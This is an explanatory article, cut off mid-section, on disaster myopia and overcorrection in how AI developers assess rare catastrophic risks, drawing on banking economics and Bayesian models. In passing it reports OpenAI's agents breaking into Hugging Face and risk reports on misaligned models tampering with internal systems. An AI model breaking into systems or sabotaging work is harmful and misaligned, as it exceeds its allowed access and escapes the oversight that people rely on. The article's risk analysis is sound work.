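# Disaster myopia and overcorrection after incidents in AI risk assessment

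## What disaster myopia and overcorrection are, and how they would show in an AI organization

Disaster myopia is a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of a rare, severe event, and the underestimate grows with the time since the last one. The economists Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring introduced the term in the 1980s to explain why banks become more exposed to crises during long periods without one. Overcorrection is the opposite error, in which people respond to a disaster or a frightening failure by raising their risk estimates or precautions beyond what the evidence from the incident supports. Companies that build artificial intelligence, and the bodies that test and regulate it, face similar hazards, which are severe, rare or so far unseen, and hard to quantify.

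Herring, in *Countercyclical Provisions, a Partial Answer to Disaster Myopia*, charts the pattern as probability over time. A flat line shows the true probability of a disaster, which nobody can observe and which Herring holds constant for simplicity. A second line shows what decision-makers believe the probability to be. It falls as the last disaster recedes, drops below the true probability, and eventually reaches a low cutoff, π*, at which people start acting as if a disaster could not happen. When a disaster does happen, the believed probability jumps above the true one, then starts falling again if calm returns.

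In banking, lenders on the downward slope charge almost nothing extra for risk and borrow heavily themselves. After the leap, they charge far more and turn many borrowers away, which deepens the crisis. Herring uses the chart to explain how banks can make their worst loans in the best of times even though no loan officer intends to make a bad loan. This can happen if good years slowly lower loan officers' estimates of the chance of default.

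The word "myopia" can mislead. Wharton's *Role of Heuristics Primer* (2020) uses it for a focus on short time horizons, and separately lists "amnesia" (forgetting the lessons of past disasters too quickly) and "optimism" (underestimating the likelihood of future losses). Disaster myopia is closer to amnesia and optimism combined. A manager who is myopic in the primer's sense, thinking only about the next quarter, may judge the size of a risk correctly and still neglect it.

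### Two mental shortcuts behind the pattern

Guttentag and Herring (1986), in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, trace the error to two heuristics. With the availability heuristic, people judge an event's probability by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, gives the standard example: most people wrongly guess that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, because words beginning with R are easier to recall. The heuristic works well for frequent events but fails when recall depends on something other than frequency. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people judged that accidents kill as many people as disease, when disease kills about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with how selectively two newspapers had reported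 deaths. Disasters also become harder to recall as time passes, which accounts for the downward slope in Herring's chart, and a recent disaster is very easy to recall, which accounts for the leap.

The threshold heuristic is the habit of treating a probability below some low level as if it were zero. Herring takes it from the economist Herbert Simon, who saw it as a way to ration attention. The habit is sensible in itself, because nobody can plan for every conceivable catastrophe, but it causes trouble when combined with the availability heuristic. People then treat a real hazard as if it were below the threshold merely because it has not occurred recently, and they stop collecting the information that might have corrected them. Guttentag and Herring therefore treat a lack of information about exposure to a shock as a good indication that nobody has thought about its probability.

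### Who assesses AI risk, and what a safety framework is

Most assessment of AI risk takes place inside the companies that develop the models. Before releasing a model, and increasingly before using it in-house, a developer tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and decides what protections it needs. Outside evaluators check some of this work. One of them, METR, published a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first evaluators to work on the company's premises.

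Evaluators' access to information varies a good deal. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking what its models can do, or the risks they pose, to the safeguards it must have in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with one, the earliest dating from September 2023. The main element is usually a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger protection. Nine of the twelve frameworks set such thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework has two threshold levels. A model that reaches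 "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI designated a model Critical for the first time in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. It had concluded that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new security holes in a wide range of hardened systems and work out attacks on them largely by itself.

(A capability threshold should not be confused with the threshold heuristic. Crossing the former obliges a company to pay more attention to a risk, while a probability that falls below the latter gets no attention at all.)

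Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a framework should also state a risk tolerance, which is the most risk the company will accept, expressed as probability and severity. Without one, outsiders have to infer the acceptable level from the company's safeguards and cannot easily tell when standards slip. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on risk tolerance. Their overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, measured against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades longer to develop them.

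Regulators increasingly rely on the same documents. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. The European Union's Code of Practice asks signatories to give one to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to show how its practices correspond to the California law and the Code.

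### Where an organization's estimate becomes visible

A risk estimate is the probability and severity that an organization assigns to a harm, whether stated in writing or implied by its conduct. Risk weighting is how much that estimate counts in decisions about testing time, budgets, release conditions and reserves. Either can change without the other. For example, a company can keep the same written estimate while cutting testing time.

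Written estimates are the easiest to find, and in AI they are mostly given in words rather than numbers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, put the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models, as does SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The rating moved in the same direction as the line in Herring's chart after a shock, but the size of the move is hard to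 judge. Without numbers, a step from "very low" to "low" could be a doubling or a hundredfold rise.

A rating can also be right even if the case for it is weak. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research "very low", but METR (2026) judged that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR reviewed the August edition of the report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

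The remaining evidence comes from an organization's conduct, including its budget, staffing and release decisions. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives a figure for how much weight a budget gives to risk, since computing power used for monitoring is unavailable for training or sales. Stelling and colleagues found a median score of zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as offering some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others. The table lists signs of each error that an outside observer might look for, with an innocent explanation for each.

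| Where to look | Would fit disaster myopia | Would fit overcorrection | Would involve neither error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written estimates | Ratings drift down when little has changed except the date | Ratings jump after a failure that testers already expected | New test results justify the change |
| Capability thresholds | The company raises a threshold as its models approach it | New thresholds cover little beyond the latest failure | Researchers learn which abilities matter |
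| Length of testing | Tests get shorter after each uneventful release | Every model waits longer, even those the failure has no bearing on | Automated tests run faster |
| Staff and budgets | Safety posts stay empty when people leave | Spending outgrows the harm it could prevent | The whole company grows or shrinks |
| Release decisions | Immediate wide release replaces staged release | The company holds back harmless models | The new model differs from the old one |

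A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, described one that lasted eleven months, during which filters meant to block dangerous biological information were off for about 133 million exchanges between Anthropic's models and outside contractors. According to 吕, an internal setting had disabled the filters for some 50,000 people, and a later review found no evidence of misuse. The same setting had switched off logging, so ordinary monitoring missed the gap. Some readers will take this as proof that a safeguard can fail unnoticed on a large scale, and others as proof that little happens when one does. Partly because of the missing logs, the eleven months looked like a quiet period until someone found the gap. A quiet period is a stretch of time without a salient incident, meaning a failure vivid and public enough to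 command attention.

### Believing a risk is small, and accepting a large one

According to Herring, lenders with disaster myopia take on more risk in a boom because they think the danger has shrunk, "not because decision-makers are consciously taking more risk". An organization that knowingly accepts a large risk does not have disaster myopia, but it can look the same from outside.

Suppose an extra month of testing costs a company $10 million and would prevent a failure that does $10 billion of damage. If the true probability of the failure is 1 percent, the expected damage is $100 million and the testing is worth ten times its price. A company that believes the probability is 0.05 percent puts the expected damage at $5 million and skips the testing. A second company estimates the probability correctly but expects to bear only a twentieth of the damage, while customers and the public bear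 the rest. Its expected loss is also $5 million, so it skips the testing too.

Only the first of these companies has misjudged the risk. Guttentag and Herring make the same distinction for banks, where managers who expect a government rescue, or whose pay depends on this year's results, can expose their firms to excessive danger even when their risk estimates are unbiased. Better information might change the first company's decision, but the second needs liability, regulation or some other reason to count harm that falls on others.

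Stated estimates have a related problem, because a company may publish them for more than one reason. 吕 reads Anthropic's disclosures of August 2026, made ahead of its stock market listing, partly as a way of telling investors that its models were still at the frontier. After a failure, a company might likewise add precautions to reassure regulators or customers, even if its staff's beliefs have not changed.

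### Why neither error can be read off an estimate that moved

Herring can draw a flat line for the true probability because the chart is a model. Nobody knows the true probability for AI, and there is little reason to think it is constant. Guttentag and Herring contrast floods with economic shocks. If the terrain and climate stay stable, several centuries of records give a good estimate of the probability of a once-in-25-years flood. Economic structures may change between shocks, so the past is a poor guide to their probability. AI is more like the economic case. Developers replace their models every few months, and they also revise their measuring instruments. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them beginning in February 2026.

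A falling estimate may therefore reflect bias or sound learning. If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, ten quiet years in a row will occur about 82 percent of the time. At 10 percent a year, they will still occur about 35 percent of the time, so ten quiet years are only weak evidence for the lower figure. AI developers already use this kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with its earlier models, alongside evidence from training and alignment tests, to support the claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Such experience is legitimate evidence, but it can also lead to disaster myopia. How much it should count depends on how closely the new models resemble the old ones and on whether anyone would have noticed a problem.

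Rising estimates are no easier to interpret. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its work and paused some training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Either could justify caution, and it is unclear from the pause alone how much each contributed. Anthropic argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI may have overcorrected, Anthropic may have been complacent, or both may have judged correctly, given their different models and safeguards.

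Even a disaster would not settle who had been right beforehand, since an event with a 1 percent chance sometimes happens. Hindsight would also distort people's judgment of who had been right. Yudkowsky describes an experiment, based on a real legal case, in which people judged whether a city should have guarded against a flood. Among those told only what the city had known, 76 percent thought the flood too unlikely to need precautions, but 57 percent of those also told that the flood had happened called the city negligent. Guttentag and Herring accept that nobody can demonstrate disaster myopia conclusively, before or after a shock. They compare it to a disease that doctors recognize by its symptoms and the conditions in which it appears, before anyone has found the cause.

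### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Theory can show how far an estimate should move, given a starting belief and a record of quiet years or failures. Only movement beyond that counts as bias. In laboratory experiments, the experimenter sets the true probability and can measure people's errors against it exactly. But these experiments are artificial, because the stakes are small and a "long" quiet period may last an hour.

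Banking provides evidence about professionals handling real money over several full cycles of boom and crisis, though the incentives that Guttentag and Herring describe also affect their decisions. For floods and hurricanes, long physical records give a rough idea of the true probability. This makes it easier to recognize that a surge of precaution after a storm, followed by a slow decline, reflects a change in people's behavior rather than in the weather.

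The conduct of AI organizations is the only direct evidence on the question. It is thin because the record is short, the notable failures cluster in a few months of 2026, and the models changed throughout. Most companies do not publish dated numbers from before and after the same incident. Forecasts and opinion polls can supply some, but the forecasters and respondents do not decide when a model is ready for release.

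## Theory: why estimates fade and jump, and how much of that is reasonable

A sound estimate of risk also falls in quiet years and rises after a disaster, so this pattern alone doesn't show bias. The case for bias depends on why experience might fail to keep people's estimates near the truth, and on how far those estimates are from what the record supports.

### Why experience fails to correct the error

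Guttentag and Herring first set out their argument in a 1984 paper on credit rationing and applied it to international banks two years later. They start from the economists John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Pure risk means people know an event's probability with complete confidence, and pure uncertainty means they know nothing about it. Most cases lie in between, depending on how often the event happens compared with how often its underlying causes change, and on how well people understand those causes. For example, anyone who understands a fair coin can give the probability of heads without seeing a toss.

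The probability of a large financial shock is hard to estimate because such shocks are rare, the economy changes between them, and nobody understands defaults as well as coin tosses. Economists often assume that people's beliefs about probabilities are right on average, an assumption called rational expectations. Guttentag and Herring cite Robert Lucas, who did much to establish this assumption, for the view that it does not apply under uncertainty. The NBER paper *Beliefs, Tail Risk, and Secular Stagnation* similarly cautions that estimates of the probability of rare events are unlikely to be accurate because data on such events are scarce.

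Markets usually correct bad estimates through losses. A lender that misjudges ordinary consumer loans soon loses money, because some borrowers default every month. A bank that ignores a shock that comes once in several decades may survive for decades, and look more profitable than its careful rivals in the meantime. When no losses correct the bank's estimate, the two heuristics can distort it. The availability heuristic lowers the estimate as the last shock recedes, and the threshold heuristic leads the bank to treat a low estimate as zero. Banks then let their exposure grow while their ability to absorb losses shrinks. If most banks do this at once, the financial system weakens.

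Better information could interrupt the process, but it costs money, and a bank that considers a shock negligible has little reason to pay for it. Guttentag and Herring argue that once banks have built up large exposures, evidence of growing danger is unlikely to change their minds, because accepting it would mean admitting that their past decisions were unwise. Psychologists call this cognitive dissonance. On this account, it takes an actual shock to change the estimate, which would explain why the line in Herring's chart jumps instead of climbing gradually.

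Guttentag and Herring also explain why nobody can prove any of this, even after a crisis. An observer would have to show that a bank's exposure was excessive and that a mistaken belief caused the excess. A crisis doesn't establish the first, because that requires knowing the true probability of the shock, or the second, because other causes could have produced the same excess.

### The conditions that feed it

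Since proof is out of reach, Guttentag and Herring put more weight on the conditions that encourage disaster myopia. One is the belief that lenders can exit quickly. Banks lending abroad kept their loans short-term because they assumed they would see trouble coming and could decline to renew. This can work for a single bank that knows more than the others, but not for all of them, because a borrowing country can seldom repay much of its debt at short notice. If the best-informed banks try to leave, they are likely to set off the crisis they fear. Banks that believe exit is easy also see no reason to study what might happen over ten or twenty years.

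An expected government rescue has a similar effect, and it also encourages banks to take the same risks as one another. A bank that fails alone can expect harsh treatment, but when a problem hits every large bank, the threat of a general crisis makes help more likely. Herring adds that copying others protects reputations, quoting Keynes's remark that a "sound" banker is one who is "ruined in a conventional way along with his fellows", so that nobody can really blame him.

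Within the firm, loan officers gain nothing by investigating rare losses if they earn bonuses on this year's revenue and expect to be in another job when the loans go bad. Guttentag and Herring also describe how the staff who limit exposure lose influence to loan officers during a boom, because the officers can point to the profits they bring in and the staff have no such figure to show.

Competition then pushes firms that do not make this error to act as if they did. A prudent bank that adds a charge for a rare shock will lose customers to banks that add nothing. Herring says the prudent bank must either lend at a price it thinks too low or leave the market. Apparent profits also attract new lenders, which drives prices down further. Existing banks can keep up their returns for a while by holding less capital, but their rivals do the same, and low capital becomes normal.

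### What the record would justify

Guttentag and Herring concede in a footnote that when shocks are very far apart, a Bayesian would behave like someone relying on the availability heuristic. A Bayesian starts with a stated belief and updates it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. The Bayesian's estimate of the probability of a shock would also fall as time passed without one and, according to the footnote, eventually reach zero. A simple model shows how much of this is right.

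Suppose that incidents arrive at random, at a constant yearly rate that nobody knows. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. A convenient way to describe a starting belief about the rate is a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. They act like an imaginary record of *a* incidents in *b* years, so the starting estimate is *a*/*b*. After *n* real incidents in *T* real years, the estimate becomes:

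(*a* + *n*) / (*b* + *T*)

With a starting belief of Gamma(1, 10 years), the estimate starts at 1/10, or 0.10 incidents a year. Ten quiet years lower it to 1/20, or 0.05. If an incident then happens, the estimate doubles at once to 2/20, or 0.10. With a firmer belief, Gamma(5, 50 years), the estimate also starts at 0.10, but ten quiet years lower it only to 5/60, or 0.083, and an incident then raises it only to 6/60, or 0.10. The table adds a much looser belief, Gamma(0.1, 1 year).

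| Starting belief | Initial yearly rate | After ten quiet years | After one incident | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(0.1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.10 | Elevenfold |
| Gamma(1, 10) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Double |
| Gamma(5, 50) | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.10 | One fifth higher |

All three estimates return to 0.10 because one incident in ten years matches the rate they started from. The proportional jump depends only on *a*, since one incident multiplies the estimate by (*a* + 1)/*a*. A big jump is therefore reasonable when the earlier estimate rested on little evidence, and even an elevenfold rise can be correct.

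The model also implies that the size of the jump after an incident should depend on how quickly the estimate faded beforehand, which gives a rough test of consistency. Suppose a company's estimate drifts from 0.10 to 0.083 over ten quiet years. This implies that the company treated its starting belief as worth fifty years of data, so a single incident justifies a return to 0.10, and a jump to 0.20 would be an overcorrection. If the estimate had instead halved to 0.05 over the same ten years, the starting belief would have been worth only ten years of data, and the company should double its estimate after an incident rather than leave it unchanged.

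A Bayesian can reason correctly and still have an estimate far from the true rate. If the true rate is 0.10 per year, ten quiet years will still happen more than a third of the time, and they lower the estimate of someone who starts with the Gamma(1, 10) belief to 0.05, half the true rate. An incident at the end of the first year would have raised the same person's estimate to 2/11, or about 0.18, nearly twice the true rate. Neither the dip below the true line in Herring's chart nor the overshoot above it is enough to show bias.

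The benchmark differs from the heuristics in two ways. First, its estimate never reaches zero, contrary to the footnote. After 90 quiet years, the Gamma(1, 10) belief still gives a rate of 0.01 a year. For a disaster that does $10 billion of damage, that is an expected loss of $100 million a year, so the evidence doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

An incident also has a lasting effect on the estimate. If one happens after ten quiet years and another ten quiet years follow, the estimate is 2/30, or 0.067, compared with 1/30, or 0.033, without the incident. It stays twice as high as it would otherwise have been, however long ago the incident happened. Under the availability heuristic, the incident's influence disappears as people forget. This test assumes a constant rate, though. If the causes of incidents change, old incidents and old quiet years should both count for less.

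Some incidents justify a larger jump than the formula gives, because the formula only counts failures and these incidents also show what is possible. *The Tail That Wags the Economy* (Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran) models people who do not know how large shocks can be and estimate the whole range from the data they have seen. An extreme event lastingly changes what they think is possible. The paper uses this to explain why economic output stayed low long after the 2008 crisis. By the same reasoning, a large and lasting rise in caution after an unprecedented failure may be ordinary learning.

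An incident can also show that the record only looked quiet, as happened with Anthropic's disabled biological filters. Months in which nobody could have seen a failure should not count toward *T*. If an investigation after an incident finds that five of ten apparently quiet years went unmonitored, someone with the Gamma(1, 10) belief should update their estimate to 2/15, or 0.13, instead of 0.10.

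### When use grows and the models change

Calendar years are a poor measure of AI experience, because the amount of use changes so quickly. A better measure is exposure, which in AI means the amount of activity in which a failure could occur, such as hours of agent operation. (For a bank, exposure is the amount at stake if a shock comes.)

Suppose use of an AI system starts at 1 unit a year and doubles every year, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units over five years. If no incidents occurred in that time, a common estimate of how high the incident rate could still be is the 95 percent upper bound, the rate at which so long a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time. For a Poisson process, this bound is about 3 divided by the exposure, or 3/31, which is roughly 0.097 incidents per unit. Next year's use will be 32 units, so the expected number of incidents that year at the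 upper bound is about 3.

If use keeps doubling every year, each year's activity slightly exceeds that of all earlier years combined, so the bound on next year's incidents stays near 3 no matter how long the clean record gets. With constant use of 1 unit a year, the bound per unit would be looser, at 0.6, but the company should expect no more than 0.6 incidents in total next year.

The upper bound is a cautious figure, but the Bayesian estimate leads to the same conclusion. With a prior of Gamma(1, 10 units), the company expects 0.1 incidents in the first year. After 31 clean units, its estimated rate has fallen by three quarters, to 1/41, or 0.024 per unit. Yet it expects 0.78 incidents over the next 32 units, nearly eight times the first year's figure. Staff could correctly conclude that each hour of use is safer than they had thought and still be wrong to relax their precautions for the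 year as a whole.

These calculations assume that the rate per unit stays the same, which is doubtful when a new model comes out each year. A model too weak to find new security holes will have a clean record on break-ins, whether or not it would misuse that ability if it had it. Its record is almost no evidence of how a model that can find them will behave.

One way to allow for this is to give old experience less weight. Suppose the company introduces one new model a year and gives the latest year's experience a weight of one half, the year before that a quarter, and so on. The 31 clean units shrink to about 10.7. The upper bound rises to 0.28 per unit, and next year's 32 units could bring up to 9 incidents instead of 3. The choice of one half is arbitrary, and a new model with better safeguards might be safer than its predecessors. But counting all 31 units at full weight also requires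 a generous assumption, that experience with the old models applies fully to the new one.

People who understand a mechanism do not need a long record to judge it, as Guttentag and Herring's coin example suggests. A developer that knew why its model behaved well, and had tested whether the reason still held at higher ability, could be more confident about a new model than the record alone would justify. Without that understanding, the estimate has to stay close to the starting belief, which is largely a matter of judgment.

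### Two theories of how beliefs go wrong

Later economists have tried to explain fading and jumping with a different heuristic, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called representativeness. It leads people to overestimate how common a group's distinctive traits are. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2017), in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, use hair color as an example. About 10 percent of Irish people have red hair, compared with 1 percent of people worldwide. Their theory predicts that people will overestimate the number of redheads in Ireland, because red hair is distinctive of the Irish and so comes to mind easily.

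The theory of neglected risks came first. *Neglected risks, financial innovation, and financial fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2011) models investors who want safe assets and do not consider certain unlikely outcomes at all. Banks create and sell too many securities that are safe only as long as those outcomes do not happen. A small piece of news can then make investors think of a neglected outcome and rush to sell. Before 2007, for instance, investors knew that house prices could fall, but the speed of the fall and the damage it did to top-rated mortgage securities surprised them.

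Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Neglected Risks*, explain how people come to ignore an outcome and later consider it again. Their investors see a series of good and bad news and judge the relative likelihood of a good and a bad outcome. They compare each outcome's Bayesian probability with its value in the previous period, then multiply the odds of the outcome that has become less likely by a number δ between 0 and 1. They are perfect Bayesians when δ = 1 and ignore that outcome completely when δ = 0.

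Suppose the bad outcome starts with a 10 percent chance and four pieces of good news arrive. In their model, a Bayesian lowers the chance to 2 percent, while investors with δ at 0.25 lower it to about 0.5 percent. Then a longer run of mixed news arrives. If it contains 1 bad item and 60 good ones, the Bayesian estimate falls to 1.7 percent and the investors' estimate falls to 0.4 percent, despite the warning. If it contains 1 bad item and 40 good ones, the Bayesian estimate rises to 2.4 percent, but the investors' estimate jumps to about 9 percent. The jump happens when bad news arrives more often than the Bayesian expected, because the bad outcome is then the one becoming more likely. Gennaioli and colleagues suggest that this is why investors stayed calm when the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in 2008 but panicked when Lehman Brothers failed later that year.

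Diagnostic expectations, the theory of Bordalo and colleagues, apply the same psychology to forecasts of a quantity that moves up and down, such as the state of the economy. Write ω for that quantity, t for the present period and E for the forecast of someone who uses all the evidence correctly. The diagnostic forecast, marked with θ, is:

Eᶿₜ(ωₜ₊₁) = Eₜ(ωₜ₊₁) + θ[Eₜ(ωₜ₊₁) − Eₜ₋₁(ωₜ₊₁)]

The term in brackets is the change in the forecast that the latest news justifies. People add θ times that change to the correct forecast, so their forecasts move in the right direction but too far. When θ = 0, their forecasts are correct.

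People who are modestly too optimistic about the average outcome can greatly underestimate the chance of disaster. Bordalo and colleagues define a disaster as an outcome more than two standard deviations below normal, which has a true probability of 2.275 percent. If good news makes people too optimistic by one standard deviation, they put the probability at 0.135 percent, about a seventeenth of the true figure. In calmer conditions a standard deviation is smaller, so it takes less excess optimism to produce the same error.

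The theories differ on what happens next. Under the neglected-risks theory, several warnings may pass without effect before opinion changes suddenly. Under diagnostic expectations, people overreact somewhat to every piece of news. Their optimism also ebbs on average once good news stops, even if nothing bad has happened, because they exaggerate the latest change and there is no longer one to exaggerate. After good news, they overestimate the chance of unusually good outcomes as well as neglecting bad ones, whereas in the 2011 version of neglected risks they overlook unlikely outcomes in general. In Guttentag and Herring's theory, estimates of risk can fall simply because time passes, without any news.

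Applied to the earlier incident rates, the diagnostic formula explains overcorrection much better than it explains a slow slide into complacency. This is only a sketch, because Bordalo and colleagues derived the formula for a normally distributed quantity. With the Gamma(1, 10) belief and θ set to 1, the correct estimate falls from 0.053 to 0.050 in the tenth quiet year, and the diagnostic estimate is 0.047, which is hardly different. If an incident follows, the correct estimate is 0.10 and the diagnostic one is 0.15. The slide reappears if people compare the present with a distant memory instead of with last year, a variant that Bordalo and colleagues mention. The correct estimate has fallen by 0.05 from its level of 0.10 ten years earlier, and subtracting that amount again gives a diagnostic estimate of zero.

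Some forecasting data support the idea of overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues studied how about 40 financial institutions forecast the credit spread, which is the extra interest that riskier companies pay compared with the government. Between 1999 and 2014, when the spread over the past year was one percentage point higher, the forecast for the next year was 0.65 points higher, but the actual spread turned out only 0.39 points higher. Forecasters expected good and bad conditions to last longer than they did. The sample covers only 64 quarters and a couple of booms and busts, which Bordalo and colleagues say is too little for a stringent test.

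### How much bias is left after learning

Krishnamurthy and Li (2020), in *Dissecting Mechanisms of Financial Crises*, tried to measure how much of the pattern rational learning can explain. In their model, funding shocks arrive at either a low or a high rate, the rate switches from time to time, and bankers must guess which applies. After a long calm, bankers think the low rate more likely and borrow more, until a shock makes their estimate of the danger jump. Krishnamurthy and Li ran one version with Bayesian bankers and another with diagnostic bankers, who give recent events too much weight.

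They compared the Bayesian and diagnostic versions with records of past crises. In the five years before a crisis, credit spreads were typically about a third of a standard deviation below a country's average, and credit relative to the size of the economy was 5 percent above its average. The Bayesian version reproduced the calm, the crash and the slow recovery, but only about half of the excess before the crisis, and the diagnostic version came closer.

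That does not mean that bias causes half of every boom, because the diagnostic version has an extra parameter to adjust, which makes it easier to fit the data. Krishnamurthy and Li also acknowledge that a richer model of the banking system might have closed the gap. They conclude in the revised abstract of *Dissecting Mechanisms of Financial Crises* that either kind of belief can match the broad patterns. The general pattern of fading and jumping is therefore weak evidence of bias, and how far estimates fade and jump compared with a stated benchmark is better evidence.

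Incentives could produce the same behavior even when beliefs are accurate. *Foreseen Risks* (Gomes, Grotteria and Wachter, 2018) models banks that understand the dangers but still lend recklessly at times. A bank that expects large future profits has a lot to lose by failing, so it chooses safer loans. When those expected profits shrink, risky lending becomes more attractive, and the model produces the familiar credit boom followed by a downturn. In an extreme case described by Guttentag and Herring, banks that have lost most of their capital "go for broke" because shareholders and managers keep the winnings from a gamble while creditors or insurers bear much of the loss.

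To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need evidence about what the bankers privately believed. Bankers with disaster myopia would likely leave their own savings exposed and be surprised by the crisis, while those who understand the risk and expect others to bear it would likely protect themselves.

### Which of the banking conditions hold for AI developers

Competition is the condition that carries over most clearly. An extra month of testing has an immediate cost if a rival releases its model in the meantime, and the benefit may never be visible. A company that pauses while a rival carries on, as OpenAI did in August 2026, bears that cost whether or not the pause was needed. As with lending, competition should reduce frequent failures, because customers will leave if a model keeps deleting their files, but they have no such experience of rare disasters. Legal duties that apply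 to every developer can reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, provided they cover the costly precautions as well as the paperwork.

The belief in a quick exit is better founded in AI than it was in banking, at least for some models. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off, and OpenAI's pause showed that a company can slow its work within weeks. But this helps little if the harm happens before anyone notices, and not at all if the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are already on other people's computers. A bank that withdraws may also start the crisis, whereas a developer that withdraws may lose its customers to a rival and hardly change the total risk.

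The parallel with banking is weakest for expected rescue, because AI developers have no equivalent of deposit insurance or of a central bank that lends to them in an emergency. They may still expect to escape much of the cost of a catastrophe, because it could do far more damage than any company could pay for. That gives them a reason to accept a risk knowingly, whereas disaster myopia means underestimating it.

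There is little evidence on pay and mobility. Researchers often move between AI companies, so some will have left before a decision they made goes wrong. Many hold shares in their employer, which gives them more reason to think long term than a yearly bonus would, though less once they can sell. Companies publish little about the important question of whether promotions and bonuses depend on launching products or on finding problems with them.

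AI companies show some signs of herding, but the signs are ambiguous. Most safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, and all are weak on risk tolerance. Companies may have copied a good idea, or they may feel safe with a gap that their competitors share. Herring warned that comparing a bank with its peers is useful only if the peers are prudent, and the same applies to AI companies.

One of Guttentag and Herring's symptoms, a lack of information about the hazard, doesn't describe AI developers well. The larger AI companies spend money on testing for catastrophes that have never occurred, which they would have no reason to do if they had rounded those risks down to zero. They could still become myopic about individual hazards. After the break-ins of 2026, staff can easily picture an AI agent attacking a computer network, but none of them has seen an AI-assisted epidemic. If the availability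 heuristic is at work, their attention should shift toward network attacks, even if test results give no reason to think an epidemic has become less likely.

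## Laboratory experiments on rare events, near misses and fear

Staff at an AI company learn about rare failures by reading threat models and risk reports, which describe what could go wrong and how likely it is, and by watching models run day after day, almost always without serious trouble. Psychologists call the first way of learning a probability "description" and the second "experience". In experiments, people tend to give a rare event more weight when they read its odds than when they learn them from experience.

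### Reading the odds and discovering them

In the best-known comparison, *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each press drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could press as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

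In one choice, which resembles running a small risk of disaster, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Only 36 percent of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who sampled its outcomes. The majority preference also differed between the two groups when the rare event was a good one.

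| Choice | Rare event | Gambled after reading the odds | Gambled after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32, or lose 3 for certain | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or lose 3 for certain | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or win 3 for certain | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or win 3 for certain | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |

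This was partly because students stopped sampling early, typically after about seven draws from each button. Seven draws will miss a 10 percent event almost half the time. Even in longer samples, more people see a rare event too seldom than too often. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 percent event, 392 will see it fewer than the expected two times, 323 will see it more than twice, and 285 will see it exactly twice. In the choice involving a loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, as did 6 of the other 13.

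A student who never saw the loss read the record correctly but was misled by it, as a Bayesian would be after a decade that happened to be quiet. The student's mistake was to rely on so few draws when more were available without penalty. AI developers cannot draw more catastrophes to improve their estimates. If each developer learns only from its own history, most will have seen fewer rare failures than the true rate implies, and a few will have seen more.

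### How much of the gap small samples explain

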